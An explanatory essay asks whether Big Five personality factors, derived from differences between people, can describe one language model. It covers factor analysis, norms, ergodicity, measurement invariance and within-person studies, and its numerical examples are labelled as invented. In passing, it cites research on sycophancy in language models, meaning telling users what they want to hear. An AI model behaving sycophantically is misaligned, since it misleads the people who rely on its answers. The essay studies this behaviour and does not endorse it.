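# Whether trait dimensions found across people can describe a single language model

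## Where trait dimensions come from and what a trait score means

The Big Five are broad dimensions of personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (or its opposite, emotional stability) and openness to experience. Each is a trait, meaning a lasting tendency on which people differ. Psychologists usually estimate a person's traits with a questionnaire, a list of short statements that the person rates from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate".

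Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In November 2026, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues gave 11 psychological inventories in Russian, including a Big Five questionnaire, to 22 models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. Their paper, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, describes a profile of each model but uses "psychological profile" only as shorthand for a pattern of answers. Other researchers interpret the scores as estimates of traits that the model has.

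Suppose a language model scores "high in agreeableness" on a personality test. Psychologists discovered agreeableness by comparing thousands of people. The model is a single respondent, and those samples included nothing like it. How the dimension arose and how the test turns answers into a score determine what "high" means for the model and whether "agreeableness" names anything in it.

### From dictionary words to five factors

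The Big Five grew out of the lexical hypothesis, which holds that the personality differences that matter most in people's dealings with each other end up as single words in their language. *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (Goldberg, 1993) traces this idea to Francis Galton. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert searched an unabridged English dictionary for such words and collected almost 18,000. They included any term that could "distinguish the behavior of one human being from that of another" (quoted in John, Naumann and Soto, 2008, *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*). The words were therefore chosen for describing differences between people before anyone calculated anything, and a tendency that everybody shares to the same degree would hardly have qualified.

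Raymond Cattell, a pioneer of statistical personality research, reduced 4,500 of the trait terms to 35 variables, mainly because factor analysis of a longer list was too expensive in the 1940s. He believed he had found about a dozen factors in them, but others who analysed his variables kept finding five. Donald Fiske did so in 1949 with self-ratings, ratings by peers and ratings by psychological staff, and Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal did so in 1961 with eight samples. John Digman, who had expected ten factors, went back to the old correlation tables and found clerical errors in two of Cattell's studies. He also noticed that solutions with six or more factors differed from study to study, while the five-factor solutions matched. Lewis Goldberg, who had coined the name "Big Five" in 1981 to stress how broad each factor is, later had people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives, a much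 broader set than Cattell's, and found the same five factors.

This record of replication is impressive, but it covers only a certain pool of words. *On the Curious History of the Big Six* argues that the word selections behind the Big Five left out some or all words about morality and honesty, which made a sixth factor harder to see. The fifth factor also varies by language, leaning towards unconventionality and rebelliousness in Dutch and towards intellect and imagination in English.

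### What a factor analysis does

Let $x$ be one person's answers to a set of items, each written as a deviation from the average answer in the sample. The factor model is

$$x = \Lambda \xi + \varepsilon$$

Here $\xi$ contains the person's positions on a few factors, which are unobserved variables that explain why certain answers correlate. $\Lambda$ is a table of loadings, which are measures of how strongly each item reflects each factor. $\varepsilon$ is the part of each answer that the factors don't explain.

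Nobody can observe $\xi$. Researchers can observe how the items vary together across people, and the model has consequences there. If the leftovers are unrelated to the factors and to one another, and the factors are uncorrelated with a variance of 1, then the covariances among the items are

$$\Sigma = \Lambda \Lambda^{\top} + \Theta$$

where $\Theta$ contains only the variances of the leftovers. When each item reflects a single factor, the correlation between two items of the same factor is simply the product of their loadings, and the correlation between items of different factors is zero.

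This example uses four items from the 50-item questionnaire of the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection. The correlations are invented and tidier than real ones.

| | Start conversations | Keep in the background | Sympathize with others' feelings | Insult people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start conversations | 1 | −0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep in the background | −0.64 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
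| Sympathize with others' feelings | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.49 |
| Insult people | 0 | 0 | −0.49 | 1 |

Two factors reproduce the whole table. The conversation items have loadings of 0.8 and −0.8 on one factor, and the product of these loadings is −0.64. The sympathy and insult items have loadings of 0.7 and −0.7 on the other, with a product of −0.49. A psychologist then reads the items and names the factors extraversion and agreeableness.

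The solution is not unique. Loadings of 0.9 and about −0.71 would also give a correlation of −0.64, which is one reason the real questionnaire has ten items per factor. A more awkward problem is that analysts can rotate the factors, like the axes of a map, and the new loadings will reproduce the same correlations. They usually choose the rotation in which each item loads mainly on one factor. Revelle (2009) recalls in *Personality structure and measurement* that Cattell recognised this freedom to rotate as the method's "Achilles heel".

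The minus signs come from how the items are keyed. Agreeing with "Start conversations" indicates more extraversion, so that item is forward-keyed, while agreeing with "Keep in the background" indicates less, so it is reverse-keyed. Questionnaires mix the two partly to expose response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one option, regardless of the item's content. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026), a study of 56 language models, illustrates this with "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Neuroticism raises agreement with the first and lowers it with the second, whereas a habit of agreeing raises both. If the members of a sample differed only in how readily they agree, the −0.64 in the table would be positive.

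### Why one answer sheet cannot yield factors

A correlation between two items describes how their answers rise and fall together over many rows of data, so it can't be calculated from a single answer sheet. If the sample is removed and the only sheet left is from a model that answered the four items 5, 1, 5, 1, the answers look like those of a sociable, kind respondent, but there is only one row. The average answer to each item is the answer itself, so every deviation is zero. The usual formula for a covariance divides by the number of rows minus one, which is also zero, so the result is undefined.

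The sheet is equally compatible with two tendencies (sociability and kindness), four unrelated ones, or a single tendency to give whichever answer sounds better. Adding more items would not show which is right, because even 300 answers would still be one respondent's row of data.

To give the model its five scores, the scorer flips the reverse-keyed answers (on a five-point scale, 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 4) and adds up the answers to the items in each factor. The grouping of items comes from analyses of human answers, not the model's, so random answers would also produce five scores.

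### What "high" means

A raw score says little alone. If ten agreeableness items give a model 42 points out of a possible 50, that could be a lot or a little. Psychologists generally turn the number into a norm-referenced score, one that has meaning only by comparison with a reference group:

$$z = \frac{\text{raw score} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Some tests report the result as a T-score, which is $50 + 10z$. *Norms and Standardized Scores* points out that examinations for airline pilots are different, because the candidate has to do well in a more absolute sense. Personality questionnaires have no pass mark of that kind. IPIP's guidance on individual scores suggests "high" for anyone more than half a standard deviation above the mean of a sample, usually one of the same sex and a similar age. If scores are normally distributed, about 31% of people are high,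 38% average and 31% low.

So the choice of group can reverse the verdict. Against people with a mean of 38 and a standard deviation of 5, the model's 42 points give $z = 0.8$, which is high. Against a set of other chatbots with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 3, the same answers give $z = -1$, which is low. (These numbers are made up as well.)

Norm groups are quite specific. Twomey and Johnson (2022), in *Open-Source Personality Trait Norms for the United Kingdom and Ireland*, built separate tables for three age groups from 18,591 people in those two countries. Norms also become outdated. *Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI)*, a critique of that clinical test's norms, reports that recent American students score about one standard deviation away from the 1990 student norms on some scales. Out of caution, IPIP publishes no norms. Its page *Information about Norms and Data Sets*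 recommends that users compute local ones, for instance from the class of students they want to give feedback to.

It is hard to say what a language model's local group would be. The instructions of the 50-item questionnaire tell respondents to describe themselves in relation to people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age, and a model has no such acquaintances. Many studies don't use norms. Fedorinina and colleagues, for example, rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 100, and GPT-6-Luna averaged 90.74 for emotional stability in one of Cattell's inventories. We can't tell from that score whether most people, or hardly any, would score as high.

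### Cattell's data box

Cattell saw that comparing people is only one way to look for factors. In 1946 he proposed what psychologists now call the data box, a block of numbers whose three sides are persons, variables and occasions. Each cell holds one person's score on one variable on one occasion. For example, 1,000 people answering 50 items every day for 100 days would fill such a box.

A researcher can fix the day and compare people, which gives a table with 1,000 rows, one per person, and 50 columns, one per item. The correlations among the columns are the between-person structure, and Cattell called their analysis R-technique. The Big Five came from tables like this. The researcher can also fix the person and compare days, which gives 100 rows, one per day, and the same 50 columns. These correlations are that person's within-person structure, and their analysis is called P-technique.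 Because the rows differ, a factor in the first table is a way in which people differ, while a factor in the second is a way in which one person changes.

Cattell, Cattell and Rhymer (1947), in *P-Technique Demonstrated in Determining Psychophysiological Source Traits in a Normal Individual*, were the first to factor-analyse one person's scores over time. They found a fatigue factor and several others that they thought they recognised from studies across people. This was encouraging, but they studied only one person, and in general, analyses within a person and across people need not agree. Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, stresses that results carry over from one to the other only under ergodicity, the strict condition that statistics across individuals at one time equal statistics across time for each individual.

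A single completed questionnaire is the line where the two tables cross. It belongs to both and is too little for either.

### How a language model produces an answer

To fill in more of the box for a language model, one has to know what can vary. A model is a mathematical function with, typically, billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which training sets. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, write its basic operation as

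$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t}; \theta)$$

The function assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far, $x_{<t}$, and the weights, $\theta$. After a prompt with a questionnaire item, it might assign 0.7 to "4", 0.25 to "5" and 0.05 to "3". The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. With greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token.

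The model's weights don't change between answers, so if it completes the same questionnaire twice with different results, the difference comes from the text before the answers or from the random sampling of its output. That text includes the model's own earlier answers in the conversation, and all of it has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once.

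This makes the layout of a test important. Fedorinina and colleagues put a whole questionnaire into one prompt, so the model's earlier answers were in its context when it produced later ones. In explaining their answers, the models sometimes mentioned avoiding contradictions. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) started a new conversation for every item and asked each item 30 times per model, so agreement between items cannot come from the model matching its earlier answers. Neither design settles whether repeated draws count as new occasions for the same respondent or as new respondents, because that depends on what one counts as the individual.

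### Comparison, organisation and explanation

"This model is high in agreeableness" can mean that it scores higher than most members of some group. Group norms and one reasonably reliable completed questionnaire are enough to support that claim, provided the items work the same way for everyone compared. Contreras compared 25 models this way, using a questionnaire about chatbot habits rather than human traits. Claude Opus 4.6's self-description scored 1.98 standard deviations less guarded than the average model's, but people who read its responses rated it slightly more guarded than average. The comparison of the models' answers was sound, but it would have misled anyone who took it for a comparison of behaviour.

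The same sentence can also mean that, within the model, sympathy, cooperation and reluctance to insult strengthen or weaken together as circumstances change. A ranking cannot show this, because a model could rank highest for agreeableness while its sympathy and politeness varied independently from one prompt to the next. The evidence would have to come from many observations of that one model.

People also often use traits to explain behaviour. Cattell thought of factors as "source traits" that cause correlated answers. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) similarly investigates "agreeableness-driven" sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in role-playing language models. It starts from psychological research that links agreeableness in people to avoiding conflict and giving up one's own position. Agreeableness can explain what a given model does only if something in that model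 corresponds to agreeableness and affects its behaviour.

Big Five answers have a poor record even at predicting a model's behaviour. Earlier studies had found a gap between answers and behaviour, but they ran the questionnaire and the behavioural tasks in separate conversations. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Maverick, a Big Five questionnaire and then, in the same conversation, tasks on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. Within each model, they varied the temperature, the random seed and the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), and checked whether answers and behaviour were correlated. Of 88 correlations, 3 were statistically significant, and only 1 of those had the expected sign. Correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours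 are weak in people too, rarely above 0.20, but if every true correlation in this study were 0.20, about 27 of the 88 should have been significant, given about 54 observations for each. However, the human figure comes from comparing people with each other, so it may not apply to one model under changing settings.

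## Ergodicity: when a pattern across people also holds within one person

Skilled typists are both fast and accurate, so in a group of typists, the faster ones make fewer errors. But any one typist makes more errors when typing faster. A correlation can therefore have one sign across people and the opposite sign within each of them. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) borrows the typing example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker.

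Typing is an easy case because everyone knows how hurrying affects it. It is much harder to guess whether people are kinder than usual on days when they are more talkative than usual, and we can't infer the answer from the correlation between kindness and talkativeness across people. Under ergodicity, the correlation within each person would have to match the one across people.

### From gas molecules to people

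The idea of ergodicity comes from the physics of gases. Nobody can follow one molecule for hours, but physicists can calculate an average over all the states that a gas could be in. In the nineteenth century, Ludwig Boltzmann assumed that this average equals the average over time. In the early 1930s, George Birkhoff and John von Neumann proved theorems about when the two averages are equal.

Birkhoff's theorem concerns a system whose state $s$ changes step by step according to a rule $T$, where $T$ leaves the overall probabilities of the states unchanged. Let $f$ be some quantity that depends on the state. If the system is ergodic, then for almost every starting state

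$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} f(T^k s) = \int f \, dP$$

The left side is the average over time along one history. The right side is the average over all states, weighted by their probability $P$. Here, "ergodic" means that the states can't be divided into separate regions, each with a positive probability, that the system never moves between.

People fall into separate regions because nobody turns into somebody else. Over the years, a calm person's average worry settles at that person's own level rather than the population's. One person's average over time can therefore match the average across people only if everyone has the same long-run statistics.

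According to *When Average Isn't Good Enough*, Peter Molenaar was apparently the first to connect this theory with psychology's habit of studying groups, in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004). "Idiographic" means concerned with particular individuals. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* illustrates ergodicity with a spreadsheet of daily physical activity, with 100 rows for people and 100 columns for days. If the process is ergodic, the mean and standard deviation of one column equal those of one row. Similarly, if smoking were ergodic and 20% of a population smoked, everyone in it would smoke for 20% of their life. Smoking isn't ergodic, and few things about people are.

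### Stationarity and homogeneity

Molenaar gives two criteria for normally distributed processes. Let $x_{it}$ be the list of person $i$'s answers at time $t$.

Stationarity means that for each person, at every time $t$,

$$E(x_{it}) = \mu_i \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(x_{it},\, x_{i,t+k}) = \Gamma_i(k)$$

The person's means, variances and covariances stay the same over time, and the relationship between scores on two occasions depends only on the gap $k$ between them.

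Homogeneity means these quantities are the same for everyone, so $\mu_i = \mu$ and $\Gamma_i(k) = \Gamma(k)$ for every person $i$. In a factor model, everyone then has the same number of factors, the same loadings, the same error variances and the same factor correlations. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, stress that everyone must also have the same mean over time, which matters a great deal for traits.

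A stationary person can still have good and bad days, as long as the distribution of those days stays the same. Hamaker and Schuurman give the example of a student's frustration while learning calculus, which isn't stationary because it will probably fall as the student improves. They add that stationarity depends on the time span, since many processes are roughly stationary for a while but hardly any are over a whole life.

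Another of their invented examples isolates homogeneity. In a diary study, everyone is less anxious after a drink, by the same amount, but in a survey of many people on one evening, those who drank more are more anxious. The correlation reverses only because people's averages differ, with heavier drinkers being more anxious in general.

If both conditions held, a study of a population would describe each of its members, and a long study of one member would describe the population. But this applies only to members of the population studied, so even perfect ergodicity among people would not show that the Big Five describe a language model.

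### What a correlation across people is made of

Write a person's scores on two items as a personal mean plus a deviation on the day:

$$x_{it} = \mu_i + w_{it}, \qquad y_{it} = \nu_i + u_{it}$$

Suppose that each person is stationary and that people's deviations are independent of each other's. On a single day, a researcher gets one pair of scores per person. Multiplying out the covariance across people gives four terms:

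$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_{it}, y_{it}) = \mathrm{Cov}(\mu_i, \nu_i) + \mathrm{Cov}(\mu_i, u_{it}) + \mathrm{Cov}(w_{it}, \nu_i) + \mathrm{Cov}(w_{it}, u_{it})$$

The two middle terms are zero, because every person's deviations average out to zero whatever that person's mean is. For the same reason, the last term is simply the average of people's own covariances. This leaves

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_{it}, y_{it}) = \mathrm{Cov}(\mu_i, \nu_i) + \text{average over } i \text{ of } \mathrm{Cov}_i(w, u)$$

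The covariance across people at one time equals the covariance of their personal means plus the average covariance within a person. The same holds for variances, so for all the items of a questionnaire together, $\Sigma = \Sigma_B + \bar{\Sigma}_W$, where $B$ stands for "between" and $W$ for "within".

In an invented example, the items "talkative" and "kind" have the same variances, and every person has the same within-person numbers.

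| | Variance of each item | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal means, across people | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Daily deviations, within each person | 1 | −0.8 | −0.80 |
| Scores across people on one day | 5 | 2.2 | 0.44 |

People who are generally more talkative are also generally kinder, but each person is less kind than usual on their more talkative days. The survey therefore shows a correlation of +0.44 between talkativeness and kindness across people, even though the correlation within each person is negative.

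Suppose the covariance of the personal means is 1.4 instead of 3, and each person's own covariance is +0.8 instead of −0.8. The sum is still 2.2 and the correlation across people is still 0.44, but now everyone is kinder on talkative days. One day's data cannot distinguish these two populations, however many people take part.

Repeated measurement helps, though slowly. Haslbeck and Epskamp, in *Observed correlations between person-means depend on within-person correlations*, point out that a person's average over a limited number of days still contains some of the daily deviations. If the days are independent, averaging over $T$ days gives a covariance matrix of $\Sigma_B + \bar{\Sigma}_W / T$, and a single questionnaire is the case $T = 1$. In the table's example, averaging over ten days brings the correlation of the observed averages to 0.71, close to the true 0.75.

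Hamaker (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, writes the same identity in terms of correlations:

$$\rho = \eta_{BX}\,\eta_{BY}\,\rho_B + \eta_{WX}\,\eta_{WY}\,\rho_W$$

Here $\eta_{BX}^2$ is the share of the variance in $x$ that comes from stable differences between people, and $\eta_{WX}^2$ is the rest. In the table this share is 0.8 for both items, so the correlation is $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times (-0.80) = 0.44$.

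If stable differences account for a different share of the variance in each item, the weights add up to less than 1. A survey can then give the wrong correlation even when the correlation of the personal means equals every person's own correlation. In one example from Hamaker's supplement, *cross sectional correlation*, both of these correlations are 0.5. But stable differences account for 20% of the variance in one item and 80% in the other, so both weights are 0.4 and the correlation across people is 0.4.

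The within-person term $\rho_W$ can also mislead, because it is not the average of individual correlations and, like that average, may not match any one person's correlation. In another of Hamaker's examples, half the people have a correlation of 0.8 and half have 0.2, so the average is 0.5. But $\rho_W$ is 0.32, because it gives more weight to people whose scores vary more, and in this example those people have the weaker correlation.

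### Traits already break strict ergodicity

People differ in their traits, so some have higher personal means than others. Under homogeneity, $\Sigma_B$ would be zero, and everyone would have the same long-run level of extraversion. Strict ergodicity is therefore incompatible with the existence of traits, and personality unsurprisingly violates it.

The open question is whether the covariance structures match, so that items that go together across people also go together within a person. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* uses "ergodic" in roughly this narrower sense. It counts height and weight as ergodic if their correlation across people equals their correlation within one child as the child grows, even though some people are taller than others.

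For factors, the question is about loadings. Suppose that a factor model describes each part of the identity:

$$\Sigma_B = \Lambda_B \Phi \Lambda_B^{\top} + \Theta_B, \qquad \bar{\Sigma}_W = \Lambda_W \Psi \Lambda_W^{\top} + \Theta_W$$

$\Phi$ and $\Psi$ contain the variances and covariances of the factors, and $\Theta_B$ and $\Theta_W$ contain what is specific to each item. Anyone who factor-analyses a single day's answers has only the sum of the two matrices to work with. Hamaker, Schuurman and Zijlmans (2017), in *Using a few snapshots to distinguish mountains from waves*, show that the resulting factors are a mix of trait dimensions, on which people differ, and state dimensions, along which a person changes. If the loadings are equal, however, so that $\Lambda_B = \Lambda_W = \Lambda$, the sum simplifies to

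$$\Sigma = \Lambda(\Phi + \Psi)\Lambda^{\top} + (\Theta_B + \Theta_W)$$

and the analysis does recover the shared loadings. Hamaker and colleagues propose a test of this equality, for which a few measurements per person suffice. It is a useful test, but $\bar{\Sigma}_W$ is an average over people. If half of them had a correlation of +0.8 between two items and the other half −0.8, with equal variances, the average would be zero, so passing the test would not show that any particular person has the shared loadings.

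### Molenaar's argument and its weak premise

Molenaar's case against standard methods can be set out in five steps:

1. Psychology is the science of how individual people function, so its results matter to it only as far as they apply to individuals.
2. Its standard methods, including factor analysis, pool data across people and so describe variation between people.
3. Results about variation between people carry over to variation within a person only if the process is stationary and homogeneous.
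4. Learning, development and adaptation involve growth or decline, so they are almost never stationary, and people also differ in how they change.
5. Therefore the results of standard methods do not, in general, apply to individuals, and psychologists have to study individuals over time.

Molenaar thinks psychologists can still look for general laws by finding what many people have in common, provided they don't start by pooling everyone's data. In the manifesto, as Hamaker and Schuurman quote it, he calls existing psychometrics "incomplete" because it lacks "the scientific study of the individual".

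The argument does not apply when trait scores are used to compare people. An employer comparing applicants, for example, wants to know how they differ, so variation between people is the right thing to study. Molenaar allows that results about this variation may also be relevant outside psychology, for instance in epidemiology.

His examples of non-stationary processes are also mostly about learning and growing up. An adult's extraversion over a few weeks is more likely to be stationary, so for the Big Five the argument depends more on differences between people.

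The weak premise is the "only if", which Fisher and colleagues had stated just as strongly. Janne Adolf and Eiko Fried replied to them in a letter, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* (2019). They accept that ergodicity would justify the step from group to individual but deny that the step requires it.

A small change to the talkativeness example shows why they are right. If each person's own covariance is +0.75 instead of −0.8, the correlation is 0.75 for the personal means, within every person, and across people on one day. The process still isn't ergodic, because people's means differ, but the correlation across people also holds within each person. "Only if" is therefore correct when every statistic has to carry over, but someone who cares about one correlation, or one set of loadings, needs only that to match.

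The covariance identity is a lawful relation between the two kinds of variation, and it holds whether or not people are alike. Molenaar's claim that there is "no lawful relation" between them without ergodicity is therefore also too strong. But nobody can work out the identity's two parts from their sum.

Adolf and Fried prefer to place processes on a continuum from ergodic to non-ergodic. The between-person and within-person levels can have "conditional equivalence", meaning that they match after researchers control for certain differences between people or changes over time. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* calls this idea conditional ergodicity, where the structures left after such controls are homogeneous and stationary. In the simplest case, researchers subtract each person's mean or remove a steady trend from each person's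 scores.

Adolf and Fried also mention clinical trials, where random assignment balances the unobserved differences between people. Researchers can therefore interpret a drug's effect as an effect within the average person, if that effect is stable over time. But a drug that helps half the patients and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero, even though it affects every patient.

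Their objection is sound, but it doesn't show that any particular result holds within one person. They agree that unconditional ergodicity is the exception in psychological data. They also say that how many differences to control for, and whether the conclusion is still meaningful afterwards, depend on the case. Without measurements of individuals over time, nobody can tell whether the five factors also hold within one person.

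*Statistics is not measurement* still makes the strong claim that variation between people is "uninformative" about variation within them, on the grounds that the ergodic theorems rule out ergodicity for anything that varies, changes and develops. But gas molecules vary all the time, and variation doesn't prevent ergodicity as long as the statistics stay constant. Even where ergodicity fails, the covariance structure across people may still match the structure within one person.

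Differences between people can also provide indirect evidence about what happens within one person, and vice versa. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* notes that researchers learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing people, even though ergodicity may well not hold in that case. It recommends turning a theory into a formal model and simulating both how one person changes over time and how people differ. Either kind of data can then provide evidence against the theory. This inference is weaker than a direct one because several theories may fit the same patterns.

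### Same factors without the same statistics

Between full ergodicity and no match at all, there is a condition that suits questionnaires well. Measurement invariance means that an answer depends on the person's position on the factors, and not otherwise on who is answering or when:

$$f(x_{it} \mid \eta_{it},\, i,\, t) = f(x_{it} \mid \eta_{it})$$

Here $\eta_{it}$ is person $i$'s position on the factors at time $t$. Suppose two people are equally agreeable at the moment, but one is keener to make a good impression. If the item "Sympathize with others' feelings" is invariant, both people have the same probability of choosing any given answer. If the keener person tends to agree with the item more strongly, it is biased.

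In the linear factor model, a person's answers at one time are

$$x_{it} = \tau_{it} + \Lambda_{it}\,\eta_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where the intercepts $\tau_{it}$ are the expected answers of someone whose factor positions are all zero. Psychometricians distinguish degrees of invariance according to how much of this equation is the same for everyone and at all times:

- Configural invariance requires the same number of factors, with the same items loading on each.
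- Weak invariance also requires equal loadings.
- Strict invariance requires equal intercepts and equal error variances as well.

Even strict invariance leaves the factors themselves free. People can have different average levels of extraversion, vary by different amounts and change over time. The process needn't be ergodic, and yet the structure carries over. To see this, take people who are each stationary, and let $\alpha_i$ be person $i$'s average position on the factors. The person's mean answers are then $\tau + \Lambda\alpha_i$, and it follows that

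$$\Sigma_B = \Lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(\alpha_i)\,\Lambda^{\top}, \qquad \Sigma_{W,i} = \Lambda\Psi_i\Lambda^{\top} + \Theta$$

The loadings are the same across people and within a person, so the same dimensions describe how people differ and how one person changes. The relations among the dimensions may still differ. For example, extraversion and agreeableness could be positively correlated across people but negatively correlated within one person.

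Under weak invariance, everyone varies over time along the same dimensions, but people don't have to differ from one another along those dimensions. If the intercepts $\tau_i$ vary from person to person, the mean answers are $\tau_i + \Lambda\alpha_i$, and $\tau_i$ can add differences unrelated to the factors. For example, one person might always rate her own helpfulness higher than another person rates his, for reasons unrelated to agreeableness.

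Molenaar thinks that requiring equal loadings can be too strict. His example is several radar stations tracking several aircraft. In the statistical model, each aircraft is a factor, and its signals at the stations are the loadings. The loadings change constantly as the aircraft move, but each factor still represents the same aircraft. The example works because an aircraft can be identified without the loadings. A factor from a personality questionnaire usually can't, so if its loadings change, it is hard to say why it should still count as the same factor.

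### An index of how much one structure leaves out

In *Toward a Psychology of Individuals*, Golino, Nesselroade and Christensen (2025) observe that few quantitative methods exist for judging whether a structure found between people is likely to hold for individuals. Their ergodicity information index is meant to fill this gap. It uses networks instead of factors, with items as points and links between associated items.

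Golino's software documentation, *ergoInfo*, outlines the calculation, which starts from one network for each person and one for the population. The software encodes the networks with prime numbers and estimates the Kolmogorov complexity of the result, which is the length of the shortest computer program that could reproduce it. No algorithm can compute this length exactly in general, so any practical value is an approximation. The software then combines the complexity of the individual networks and that of the population network into one number.

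If 100 people have the same network, a program can store it once and repeat it, so a single population network leaves out very little. If instead they have 100 unrelated networks, the program has to store nearly all of them, and a single network is a poor summary.

Because the networks consist of associations, differences in people's average levels don't by themselves count against ergodicity, so the index measures what matters for traits. By default, it considers only which links exist, not how strong they are, though researchers can choose to include the weights. It also gives one value for a whole sample, so it can't show whether the population's structure fits a particular person.

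### Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy

Discussions of ergodicity often include two older but distinct ideas, Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy. Ergodicity is a property of a process in a population, Simpson's paradox is a pattern in data, and the ecological fallacy is a mistake in reasoning.

Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, define the paradox as an association in a population that reverses direction within its subgroups. The typists are an example, if each typist's attempts count as a subgroup, and so is the table with +0.44 across people and −0.80 within them. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* treats the paradox as one example of non-ergodicity. Ergodicity can also fail without a reversal, as when Hamaker's 0.5 within every person becomes 0.4 across people.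 Simpson's paradox can also occur in data that don't involve time, for instance when a treatment looks worse overall but better among men and among women separately.

The ecological fallacy is drawing a conclusion about individuals from a result about groups, without grounds for thinking that the result carries over. People often trace it to a 1950 paper by the sociologist William Robinson, but the psychologist Edward Thorndike had described it in 1939 (Kurz, 2019, *Individuals are not small groups, II*). Robinson showed that a correlation across areas can differ greatly from the correlation across the people who live there. Psychologists have applied the term one level down, to conclusions about one person over time drawn from a sample of people.

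Someone can commit the fallacy and still be right. In the modified example, where all the correlations are 0.75, a researcher who looked only at the survey and concluded that each person's own correlation is 0.75 would be correct by luck. A researcher who finds a reversal and reports both correlations has found Simpson's paradox without committing any fallacy.

Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025), in *Ecological fallacy*, warn that the mistake of applying a pattern across people to one person often comes from switching from plural to singular. For example, researchers find in a survey that couples who argue more often also feel closer, then explain how arguing helps a spouse feel closer to their partner.

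Hamaker and Hoekstra also find the fallacy in a well-known defence of the five-factor model. In 1992 Robert McCrae and Oliver John wrote that the changes within an individual "seem to be mirrored by interindividual differences" in how people characteristically think, feel and act. If the only evidence for this is that five factors appear across people, Hamaker and Hoekstra are right to object. But the claim can also be read as a hypothesis, which researchers can test by having the same people fill in a personality questionnaire every day for several months.

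## Whether the Big Five appears within individual people

In one such study, *The Big Five as States* (1998), Peter Borkenau and Fritz Ostendorf asked 22 students to rate, every day for 90 days, how well 30 adjectives described them that day. The students used a seven-point scale, and the adjectives included "sociable", "helpful" and "bad tempered". The list had six adjectives for each of the Big Five, and across people it produced the usual five factors.

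This gave Borkenau and Ostendorf 22 tables, each with 90 rows, one per day, and 30 columns, one per adjective. Researchers can pool such tables or analyse each separately, and the choice greatly affects the result.

### Five factors in the pooled data

Researchers pool the tables by subtracting each student's average from that student's ratings and analysing everyone's daily deviations together. This estimates the average within-person structure, $\bar{\Sigma}_W$ in the covariance identity. In Borkenau and Ostendorf's data, this structure resembled the Big Five. On days when students felt more sociable than usual, they also tended to feel livelier, much as sociable people tend to be lively.

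Larger studies agree. *Psychometric Evaluation of a Big Five Personality State Scale* tested daily questionnaires of 10 and 20 items in three samples totalling 1,041 people. Five factors fitted the data well both across people and within them. *The Gaussian Graphical Model in Cross-sectional and Time-series Data* (2016) reanalysed two samples of people who had repeatedly reported on their neuroticism, extraversion and conscientiousness, with at least two hours between reports. It estimated a network of the average within-person links between items at the same moment. The strengths of these links correlated at 0.94 between the two samples, compared with 0.70 for the network of links between people's averages. The pooled within-person pattern is therefore not limited to one small group of students.

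McCrae and John's claim that changes within an individual mirror the differences between people therefore holds fairly well for the average person. Testing it for a particular person requires that person's separate table, because pooling data across people can hide opposite patterns.

### Two, three or four factors in single students

Many of the students' individual factor structures differed from the pooled one. In *The New Person-Specific Paradigm in Psychology* (2009), Molenaar and Cynthia Campbell reanalysed the daily ratings separately for each student. According to Lundh's *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* (2023), they found two factors in some students, three in others and four in others. The loadings also differed, so students with the same number of factors did not necessarily have the same factors. Molenaar and Campbell concluded that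 the Big Five structure does not apply to the variation within each person.

Some of this disagreement may be noise. Ninety days is a small sample for a factor analysis. If two adjectives are unrelated in a student's life, the correlation estimated from 90 independent days has a standard error of about 0.11, and 30 adjectives have 435 correlations. Moods that last several days make the estimates even less precise. A weak factor can therefore appear in one student's data and not in another's by chance.

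A factor can also be missing because the person doesn't vary on that trait. If a student is equally orderly every day, her data contain no variation from which to extract a conscientiousness factor. The analysis would correctly find fewer than five dimensions of change, but conscientiousness can still describe how she differs from other students.

Comparing loadings directly suggests smaller differences between students than counting factors does. The comparison covered only three of the 22 students and only the adjectives about extraversion and agreeableness. For every pair of these students, the usual fit criteria favour a model with equal loadings. This is the weak invariance described earlier, under which people change along the same dimensions. The criteria do not favour equal intercepts, however, so the students also differed in ways that the two factors don't explain. The analysis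 also assumed that each student had those two factors, which is doubtful for one student because their agreeableness ratings correlated so poorly with one another.

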